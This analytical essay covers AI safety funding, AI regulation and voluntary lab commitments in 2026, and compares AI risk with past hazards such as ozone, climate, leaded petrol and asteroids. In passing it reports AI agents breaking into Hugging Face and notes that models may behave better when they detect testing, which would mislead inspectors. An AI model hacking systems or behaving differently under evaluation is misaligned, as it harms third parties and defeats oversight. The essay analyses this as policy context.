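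Funding now seems to be growing faster than the number of people who can spend it well. About 30 of Coefficient Giving's staff work directly on AI safety grants, so each would have to place more than $30 million in 2026. The head of the team says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that staff time is the main limit on its work. The bulletin lists only two people for the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million.

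### Spending on AI itself

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* uses company filings to track capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent $376 billion in 2025 and $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the last quarter matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about $699 billion, nearly 400 times what the safety funders expect to give. In 2025 the ratio was nearly 700 to one.

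These ratios exaggerate the gap. The filings don't separate AI from other uses of data centres, and much of the money pays for serving customers rather than making models more capable. The philanthropic total for safety also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, such as the staff Anthropic moved from building models to safety and security. The companies publish no comparable figures for this spending.

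Whether safety work needs more money depends on how much risk the next grant would remove, and nobody can measure that yet. A large gap does not prove the need, because a small budget is sometimes enough. NASA, for example, found most of the large asteroids for about $4 million a year.

### Laws with penalties

The strictest binding rules on catastrophic risk are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Since August 2025, companies that release the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary compliance code lists loss of control and assistance with biological weapons among these risks. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

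The Act's delays mostly affect rules on other harms. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, after companies complained that the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products. The duties on the most capable models stayed in place.

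California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and must not punish employees who raise safety concerns. A company can largely decide what to put in its plan, but the state can fine it for not following the plan. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size.

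New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. Neither state law requires a company to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

President Trump opposes new federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete. Trump has instead set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence. The task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a report on the risks of AI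 in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

### Promises made in Washington and Paris

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop models from hacking other systems. The accord addresses the kind of failure that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

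Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what the accord covers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only regulation, legal liability and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favourable. It calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open.

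The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company should have a team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, anyone can now check whether a company has hired an auditor, which makes the promise harder to abandon quietly.

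The written commitments in the Paris Declaration of 9 November go further. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to be able to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation where it is proportionate to the risk. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The text mentions loss of control and biological and chemical weapons. Nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies signed it. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the declaration and the White House accord.

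On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most, but it might have to be vague to win their support. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may not impose any duties until those principles are agreed.

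The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later, Trump said he had not wanted to cooperate much because America was ahead.

### Which harms the rules address

| Harm | Examples of binding rules | Examples of promises |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | EU rules for the most capable models; California and New York's frontier laws | White House accord; Paris Declaration |
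| Harm to children from chatbots | California's 2025 law on companion chatbots | Companies' own protections for teenagers |
| Fake sexual images | The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 | Companies' policies against making them |
| Unfair treatment at work | An Illinois law on AI in hiring; the EU's delayed high-risk rules | Companies' own principles for fair AI |
| Costs of data centres | A Texas law that allows power cuts to large new sites in an emergency | Promises to support local schools and reduce energy costs |

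Congress has passed a binding law on fake sexual images, which have identifiable victims, but relies on executive action and promises to deal with the risk of catastrophe. Duball finds that state legislatures concentrate on narrower subjects, particularly chatbots and automated decisions. This fits the history of drug regulation and disaster relief, in which victims have prompted action.

But most of these laws had aims other than preventing catastrophe, so their focus on other harms does not make them poorly targeted. A rule that makes chatbots safer for teenagers can be useful in its own right. Such rules also don't necessarily crowd out laws aimed at catastrophe, since California passed its chatbot law and its frontier AI law within weeks of each other.

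None of the rules in the table does much for people who lose their jobs to AI, although the public worries a great deal about job losses. The Illinois law forbids discrimination when an employer uses AI to choose workers, but it does not stop the employer from replacing workers with AI.

Older laws can also matter. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face break-in that accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer crime law. If the suit succeeds, companies will have a financial reason to control their agents, regardless of what they have promised the White House.

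### Who will get the new money?

Some people who work on AI safety think much of the new money will go to the wrong places. Grantmakers with little time to assess strangers tend to choose reputable organisations and researchers at well-known institutions, most of them in a few rich cities. Someone who drafts AI rules in Lagos or Jakarta may do valuable work without the credentials these grantmakers look for.

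The same critics expect technical research to receive most of the money and advocacy to be underfunded. This is partly because American private foundations cannot legally fund election campaigns and can do very little to support lobbying. Donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic may also prefer funding work to make AI development safer over funding a campaign to stop it. In such a small field, one funder's preferences matter a great deal. According to the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025 and will provide over half in 2026.

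Advocacy was in a better position by the autumn. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that committees supporting AI safety had become a major source of election money. Leading the Future, the industry-backed committee that had started the year with far more money than they had, reported no new donations in the third quarter. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, describes the same trend.

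Some donors also support work outside the laboratory. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports on a group close to the safety movement that is paying for news coverage of AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do. Jaan Tallinn, who funds one of the older grant programmes, includes speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. These sums are small compared with $1.8 billion, and election money tends to stop after the election. The critics are probably still right that campaigners will find steady funding harder to get than researchers do.

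A law that requires testing needs good tests, so research and advocacy may be more useful together than either is alone. Research therefore doesn't necessarily receive too much support.

Researchers also disagree about which technical work deserves support. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), the researcher Dan Braun complains that jobs and grants favour unambitious projects. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety group, replies that trying to understand the inner workings of models was probably bad for the field overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. He wishes they had taken a more practical approach earlier, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic have now done. If he is right, some of the field's effort went to an approach that could not yet succeed. But researchers had to try it to find out how hard it was, and the work led to some of the monitors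 Anthropic now uses.

Funding for AI safety is also vulnerable because it depends partly on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, explains that the next wave of donations depends on these companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic has done so, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not do so this year. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that several major donors have much of their wealth in AI. One respondent cited Claude's estimate of 10 per cent and thought it might be too low. Another suggested that a crash might matter less because safety work would be less urgent if AI had stalled, though organisations that had hired staff in expectation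 of the money would still face a shortfall.

### The case against spending so much

Sceptics' more basic objection is that this money could prevent harm that is certainly happening. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the most effective ones save a life for roughly $5,000. If they could use $1.8 billion at that price, they would save 360,000 lives. A year of AI safety spending would save as many people, on average, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by 0.036 percentage points.

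The share of the risk that a year's spending would need to remove depends on the initial risk. It is only about one part in 550 at the 20 per cent chance given by the Forecasting Research Institute's worried group, but almost a third at the sceptics' 0.12 per cent. Sceptics could therefore support a very effective $10 billion programme and still think that the present spending should go to malaria nets. An existential catastrophe would probably kill far more than a billion people and might prevent future generations from existing. Counting these losses would reduce the share required, but many people doubt that anyone can put a sensible value on future generations' existence.

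Coefficient Giving faces this choice because it also funds global health. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to work on public health and was at first somewhat sceptical about its interest in AI, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

Some safety work has already been useful in practice. Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood Research and still funds it, with a grant that Stan puts at $36 million. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate. Such a group takes years to build, so donors had to fund it before anyone knew what it would be needed for. Redwood's role is better evidence of useful effort than the number of grants, though it doesn't show that the investigation made another break-in less likely.

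### What has gone wrong, and what nobody can judge yet

Congress is now the main place where concern about AI fails to produce effort. It has left the most dangerous systems to state laws, the task force and voluntary promises. Donors, two large states and the EU have all acted.

There is some evidence that concern about AI has produced poorly targeted effort. Opposition to data centres does little to make models safer, and donors will probably overlook good projects because there are too few grantmakers. The arguments over interpretability suggest that some research was premature. The White House accord at least gives auditors the realistic task of checking whether a company's controls work.

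There is little sign so far that the response to concern about AI costs more than the harm. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents is cheap for a company with billions in revenue. The proposed long pauses and limits on capability would be expensive, but no government has imposed either.

It is too early to judge most of the new rules. The Commission has had the power to fine frontier developers for only four months, New York's law has not taken effect, and the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run until about February 2027. It is also too early to know what grants made in 2026 will achieve, since many fund work that will take years. The outside auditors may provide the first useful evidence. If one of them finds a serious fault and the company delays a model because of it, the accord will have had an important effect. A year of favourable reports would be harder to interpret,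 because it could mean that the controls work or that the auditors did not look hard enough.

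## Which past hazards does AI risk resemble?

The results of the new AI rules will take years to appear. Until then, people who want to know how well governments will handle AI compare it with older hazards, often choosing one that suits their argument. Researchers studying global health and British regulation have been more systematic, comparing several problems on several features at once.

### Eleven factors in global health

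Governments and donors have given a great deal of money to HIV/AIDS and child immunisation but little to pneumonia and malnutrition, which also kill many people. Shiffman and Smith (2007), in *Generation of Political Priority for Global Health Initiatives*, listed eleven factors that might explain such differences. Four concern the people who campaign on a problem: whether they agree with one another, have a respected leader, run strong organisations and have grassroots support. Two concern how they describe the problem, among themselves and to outsiders. Two concern the political setting, such as whether a disaster has created an opportunity to act. The last three are how easily people can measure the problem, how much harm it does, and whether a cheap, proven remedy exists.

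Jeremy Shiffman and Stephanie Smith thought that probably none of the eleven factors was necessary or sufficient for a health problem to win support. AIDS received strong support even though its campaigners quarrelled, and polio kept its funding while causing little of the world's illness.

The list includes an available fix and organised campaigners, and it partly covers scientific agreement. It has no separate factor for industry opposition, perhaps because few people profit from pneumonia or deaths in childbirth. It explains how much attention and money a problem receives, rather than how many lives are saved.

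Two years later Shiffman himself criticised the list because it had no theory behind it and did not show which factors mattered most. He proposed that the campaigners, their ideas and their institutions mattered most, and that a problem's size mattered less than how convincingly people portrayed it. In the early 2000s HIV/AIDS received more than a third of the major donors' health funding, although it caused only about 5 per cent of the death and illness in poorer countries. The respiratory disease SARS killed several hundred people but attracted enormous resources.

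The number of deaths can't explain the funding in these examples, but that doesn't mean clever portrayal does. Both diseases were new, infectious and frightening to people in rich countries, so AIDS campaigners could appeal to a dread that malnutrition didn't evoke.

### Three matched pairs

A later project made better comparisons. *The Emergence and Effectiveness of Global Health Networks* (Shiffman, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) brings together the project's studies of six networks of campaigners, researchers and officials. The project arranged the networks in three pairs: tuberculosis and pneumonia, maternal and newborn deaths, and tobacco and alcohol (Shiffman, 2017, *Four Challenges That Global Health Networks Face*). In each pair, the first problem got more attention although it did no more harm than the second.

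The networks for tuberculosis, maternal survival and tobacco control agreed more on what the problem was and recruited more allies outside medicine. Tobacco campaigners won a binding treaty in 2003, while alcohol campaigners, who were mostly researchers from rich countries, got a non-binding global strategy in 2010. Smith and Shiffman (2016) found in *Setting the global health agenda* that maternal survival became a priority two decades before newborn survival, even though newborn deaths were the larger burden.

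Maternal health campaigners long disagreed over whether to push for a skilled attendant at every birth or emergency care for women with complications. In the mid-2000s leading campaigners settled on a programme that included both, and support grew, helped by pressure on governments to meet a United Nations target. People who worry about AI are having a similar argument over whether to make it safer, slow it down or stop it. They could probably agree on outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but a programme cannot include both a ban on more capable models and a plan to build them carefully.

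The tobacco network also refused members who had contact with the industry. By contrast, Anthropic pays for some of the election work of AI safety campaigners and employs many safety researchers. But alignment researchers learn most from the newest models, which the companies own, while scientists could study lung cancer without a cigarette company's help.

Comparing matched pairs of health problems removes some differences but leaves others. *Global Alcohol Harm Network* (Casswell, 2017) points to the alcohol companies, which had watched what happened to tobacco and promoted a description of the problem that suited them. *State Support*, another reply to Shiffman, argues that he gives too little weight to governments. The researchers also knew which problems had done well when they judged how united each network was. Shiffman told American University (2016) that nobody could predict the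 fate of a health problem from the strength of its network.

### Nine British regimes

*The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, compares nine sets of British rules. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) lists their subjects: dangerous dogs, convicted paedophiles, local roads, radon gas at home and at work, benzene at work and in the open air, and pesticides in food and in drinking water.

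Three explanations could account for why government regulates some risks strictly and others hardly at all. The first is that it only corrects market failures, so it steps in where people can't easily find out about a risk, avoid it or sue over it. The second is that it follows public opinion, so the strictest rules apply to whatever alarms people. The third is that it follows organised groups, so the rules suit whoever lobbies best.

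Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999), in *Explaining risk regulation regimes*, had already tested the first explanation on four of the hazards. Only the rules on dogs fitted it, and even they did not fit completely. The government did more than expected about some risks and less about others. Public opinion and organised interests both had an effect, sometimes in opposite directions.

The book divides regulation into setting a goal, gathering information about whether people are meeting it, and changing their behaviour if they are not. Its most useful finding is that public opinion has the most influence when officials set the goal, and that this influence can disappear later. The Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation's *Risk&Regulation* (2001) gives three examples. Europe set very strict limits on pesticides in drinking water, as the public wanted, but the British government did not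 enforce them in England and Wales for years because it wanted to avoid the cost. The transport lobby won a long delay to European rules on air quality. Police constables briefly enforced the unpopular Dangerous Dogs Act, then went back to allowing every dog "one free bite".

Radon could cause 2,000 deaths from lung cancer a year, yet the government only recommended limits on exposure at home. The gas seeps naturally out of the ground, so householders have nobody to blame.

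AI rules can be checked for the same three parts of regulation: setting goals, gathering information and changing behavior. The White House accord sets goals, and its auditors will gather information, but nothing in it forces a company to change its behavior. The European Union's rules have all three parts. Public concern about AI could produce strict goals but still reduce the risk very little if the concern fades before anyone has to enforce them.

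### Nine hazards on six features

The table applies the six features to eight past hazards and AI. The scores for past hazards are as of the date shown, to limit hindsight bias.

| Hazard | Dread | Visible victims | Scientific agreement | Available fix | Industry opposition | Organised campaigners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Useful |
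| Climate, 1997 | Low | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Too little effort |
| Leaded petrol, US, 1973 | Low | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Useful, decades late |
| Acid rain, US, 1990 | Low | Low | High | High | High | High | Useful, years late |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | Cheap, against a danger that proved small |
| Year 2000 bug, 1999 | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low | Useful in part, wasteful in part |
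| Asteroids, 1998 | Low | Low | High | High | Low | Low | Useful for large ones, slow for smaller ones |
| Nuclear power, Germany, 2011 | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High | Probably cost more than it saved |
| AI, December 2026 | High | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Too early to judge |

Several scores are open to dispute. The table counts a fix as available only if people could adopt it without giving up most of what the product did for them. Germans could close their reactors and still have electricity, but in 1997 nobody could run an economy without fossil fuels, so climate change is scored as having no available fix that year. One could argue that burning less coal was a fix, since it would always have slowed climate change. Halting AI development might also work, but it is not an available fix under the table's rule.

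Leaded petrol gets only a medium score for opposition because General Motors needed unleaded fuel, while the additive's makers fought to keep lead. Nuclear power gets a medium score for victims because reporters could interview Japanese evacuees, although nobody could point to deaths from radiation. The year 2000 bug had no popular movement, but suppliers who profited from repairs applied some of the pressure that campaigners apply for other hazards. The scale has only three grades, so it misses some differences. For example, ozone in 1987 and the climate in 1997 both score medium for scientific agreement, although scientists agreed more about ozone.

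The scores for AI are even less certain. The high score for dread is inferred from polls about survival and control, and few voters call AI their top issue. The score for visible victims is low if only victims of a catastrophe count. Most of the visible victims were harmed by chatbots, though Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports a surge in harmful incidents of all kinds. Agreement is low because informed people's estimates of the risk by 2100 differ more than a hundredfold, although many researchers agree that the danger deserves more work. The score for an available fix is low because nobody knows how to align much more capable systems, although current methods work on today's failures. Opposition is medium because Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for limits that Meta and many investors reject.

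### If the doubtful scores are wrong

A crude count shows how much depends on these judgements. If high counts as 2, medium as 1 and low as 0, the distance between AI and another hazard is the sum of their differences across the features. AI differs from ozone by one grade on each of four features (victims, agreement, fix and campaigners), so the distance is 4.

Nuclear power is also at 4, and climate is at 5. Leaded petrol and recombinant DNA are at 6, the year 2000 bug is at 7, and acid rain and asteroids are at 9. The two hazards closest to AI are therefore a success and a probable overreaction, and the next closest, climate, is the clearest case of too little effort.

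Changing one score for AI is enough to change the order:

- If a fix is available after all (high), nuclear power is closest at 2, with ozone, leaded petrol and recombinant DNA at 4.
- If dread is low, climate is closest at 3.
- If the industry unites against rules (high opposition), climate is closest at 4.
- If chatbot victims don't count (low), ozone is closest at 3.
- If experts actually agree (high), the three nearest hazards keep their places.

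The count gives every feature the same weight, which is hard to defend. An available fix seems to matter more than most of the others, and doubling its weight would tie ozone with climate, ahead of nuclear power. A forecast that changes this easily is unreliable, but the comparison is still useful for identifying what to watch: whether a working remedy appears, whether the public stays frightened, and whether the companies asking for limits keep asking once the limits cost them money.

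### Hazards nobody can learn from

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, distinguishes rare catastrophes from the "tragedy of the commons", in which, for example, each fisherman gains by catching more until the fish run out. People sometimes solve commons problems because they see the damage, learn from it and agree on limits. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that societies misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophic risks, which give them no such experience.

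*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture by Wiener, gives three reasons people neglect rare catastrophes. People judge danger by the examples they remember, and they remember no such catastrophe. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths. The threat of punishment also deters too little, since a large enough disaster would leave nobody to sue and perhaps no court to hear the case. Wiener concludes that the best reason for acting early is that people could not learn from the event. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, because it can shrink with time.

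The history of concern about asteroids fits this fairly well. MacAskill (2022) recalls in *What NASA's Spaceguard can teach us about our uncertain future* that most scientists did not take the risk seriously even after some had proposed that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Interest grew after a comet hit Jupiter, which gave people an example of an impact without harming them.

Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern for hazards in the news. It is not clear that AI fits this expectation, because the opinion polls and the survey of AI researchers asked different questions and so cannot be used to tell which group worries more. But the public has plainly noticed the risk without any experience of it, perhaps because films supplied examples. The neglect that Wiener describes appears in how people vote, since so few treat AI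 as their top issue.

People can also learn about AI before a catastrophe. Investigators learned how agents cooperate from the break-in at Hugging Face, and researchers deliberately train misaligned models to study them. These lessons are useful only if small failures resemble large ones, which they may not if a more capable system would fail in ways that a weaker one cannot.

Precaution can do harm too, and Wiener warns that a measure against one catastrophe might make another more likely. Germany's extra coal is an example on a smaller scale. Dario Amodei makes a similar argument against a full pause, objecting that authoritarian states might get ahead. His objection would be weaker if a treaty also bound those states.

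### A search for analogies in 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look for past events that might show how well governments would cope. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* reports the first results. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI smarter than people. Sinick and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, chose six ways in which a past case could resemble it:

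1. The threat may become serious at an unpredictable time.
2. The world may have very little experience of it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult cooperation between countries.
4. Preparing may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit the whole world.

These criteria mostly describe the problem itself, and none covers opposition from industry or pressure from campaigners, which had a large effect on the response to most of the hazards in the table.

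By these criteria climate change was a poor match. Its harm falls mainly on poor people in poor countries, so politicians in rich ones have less personal reason to act, and MIRI considered its expected damage far smaller than that of AI. The first difference is real and resembles the mismatch that made the Kyoto Protocol hard to negotiate. The second assumes that the danger from AI is very large, which sceptics deny. They could accept everything MIRI wrote about the climate and still judge the two hazards similar in size.

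Sinick called the 2008 financial crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will succeed in handling AI risk. The crisis hurt most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent it. Senior officials were overconfident and dismissed a regulator's warnings, and agencies neglected some dangers because each thought another was responsible. People might treat AI the same way if they think the risk to themselves is small.

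"Small" seems right, because his account of the crisis relied on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and he had not worked out how much preparation could have prevented the crash. The comparison has also weakened in one respect, because the heads of several AI companies have publicly asked for limits, whereas few heads of large banks asked for tighter rules before 2008. The gaps between agencies are a closer match, since the United States still has no law that makes one regulator responsible for catastrophic risk from AI.

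MIRI learned less from other cases. Estimates of the damage from solar storms ranged from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Even the highest estimate adds up to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, compared with an estimated $13 trillion cost to Americans from the financial crisis. Smallpox had killed people for thousands of years before the world eradicated it, so governments knew what they were fighting. Sinick thought leaders' mistakes in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis were a bad sign even if the chance of nuclear war was only 1 per cent, because those leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid one. He studied this case and CFCs only briefly. MIRI named recombinant DNA and asteroids as cases to study next, and both turned out better than the financial crisis.

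### Climate politics and the Iraq War

Some campaigners still expect a struggle over AI like the one over climate change, with experts and the public against companies and governments. That precedent would be discouraging. According to Scientific American's *Climate Change Is a Fourfold Tragedy*, most greenhouse gas emissions have come since 1980, a period of intense focus on solutions. After the weak Kyoto Protocol, countries tried to reach a stronger agreement in Copenhagen in 2009, but the talks broke down (Sekeris 2015).

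The two sides are less clearly divided over AI than over climate change. Experts disagree about the danger, some of the largest AI companies want binding rules, and American voters are less split by party. But if one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other may come to oppose it, and the issue would then look much more like climate politics.

The Iraq War is a different kind of warning. Before September 2001, one faction of American politicians and officials, among several, had wanted for years to remove Saddam Hussein. George W. Bush had campaigned against rebuilding other countries. The attacks of 11 September had no connection with Iraq, but they frightened the government and seemed to confirm the faction's general view that hostile states were a danger and America should use its power. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not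 to exist.

On this reading, a shock helps whoever already has a plan that roughly fits the mood, whether or not the plan addresses what happened. The American drug law that followed the thalidomide disaster fits this pattern. The pressure need not come from voters. In the Iraq case, most Americans were not demanding an invasion until their leaders began to argue for one.

An AI disaster that fell short of catastrophe could therefore give power to people who want strict limits on development, or just as easily to those who want the military to take over the most advanced models or to race China harder. Having a better plan ready would improve the odds of a good response, but it might not be enough. The State Department had organised detailed studies of how to govern Iraq after Saddam, but the Pentagon made little use of them. Large shocks also do not always have wide effects. COVID-19 killed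 millions of people without producing a comparable drive against worse pandemics.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a mild test of the idea. So far, the response has been weaker than the response to the September 2001 attacks but better targeted, because the White House accord that followed the break-in covers that kind of failure.

### The case for the successes

Ozone depletion is the most hopeful comparison. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and a small number now build the most capable AI models, so rules that bind only a few companies can have a large effect. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs once it could expect its competitors to face the same limits. Amodei and Sam Altman likewise say that their companies cannot slow down much alone. The public fears AI, as Americans feared skin cancer from ozone loss. The ozone treaty lets its members tighten limits as evidence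 arrives, and a similar treaty would suit AI, whose risks nobody can measure well.

The biologists who paused some of their own experiments in 1974, without agreeing on the size of the danger, are another encouraging precedent.

The comparisons with ozone and recombinant DNA are both weak because restricting AI would cost companies more. DuPont sold many other products and was developing substitutes for CFCs, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI and have no proven safe version of a much more capable system to offer instead. Hardly any industry depended on recombinant DNA in 1975, whereas technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it in data centres for AI. The comparison with ozone would become much better if alignment research produced a method that was inexpensive for developers and that inspectors could check.

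### The case for the failures

Efforts to reduce AI risk could fail as climate policy did. No affordable remedy is ready, AI is becoming part of the whole economy, and each country fears that its rivals will gain if it holds back. A government that restricts AI bears the losses immediately, while much of the benefit goes to people abroad. Emissions kept rising for decades after scientists and campaigners had won the public argument, so favourable polls or summit declarations are not good evidence that the danger from AI is shrinking.

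The response to AI risk could also fail through too much caution, as Germany's nuclear policy probably did. Dread of AI is high, and estimates of the odds of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet and that people can stay in control of it without drastic government action. If that is right, a long halt to AI development might delay new medicines and other benefits to prevent something unlikely, much as closing reactors led to deaths from coal smoke.

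Too little effort currently looks like the more likely of the two failures, because no government has imposed a costly limit on AI development. A serious accident could change that quickly, as Fukushima changed Germany's nuclear policy.

### What the table has no precedent for

AI companies are unusual in asking for limits on their own work, but DuPont and the biologists did so before them. Three other aspects of AI are harder to find in past hazards.

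None of the eight past hazards could react to being studied. CFCs behaved the same way whether or not anyone was measuring them, but an AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Tobacco and lead companies misled investigators, and inspectors learned to look for that. An honest AI company may still give inspectors wrong evidence, because its model behaved differently during testing.

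AI also helps to build its successors. Acid rain had no such feedback, so officials who spent ten years studying it faced much the same problem at the end as at the beginning. Ten years of study might be useless for AI if its abilities change completely within two. Those abilities may also speed up the search for a remedy, since AI agents already do some alignment research, but nobody knows whether that search will move faster than the changes in AI.

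Finally, a permanent loss of human control over AI would leave no chance to try again. By contrast, the United States took about fifty years to begin removing lead from petrol and could still protect the children born afterwards. A very large asteroid is the closest match because it could also end civilisation in a single event. But astronomers can calculate a known asteroid's path decades ahead, and observing it doesn't alter that path, whereas an AI system might behave differently when observed.
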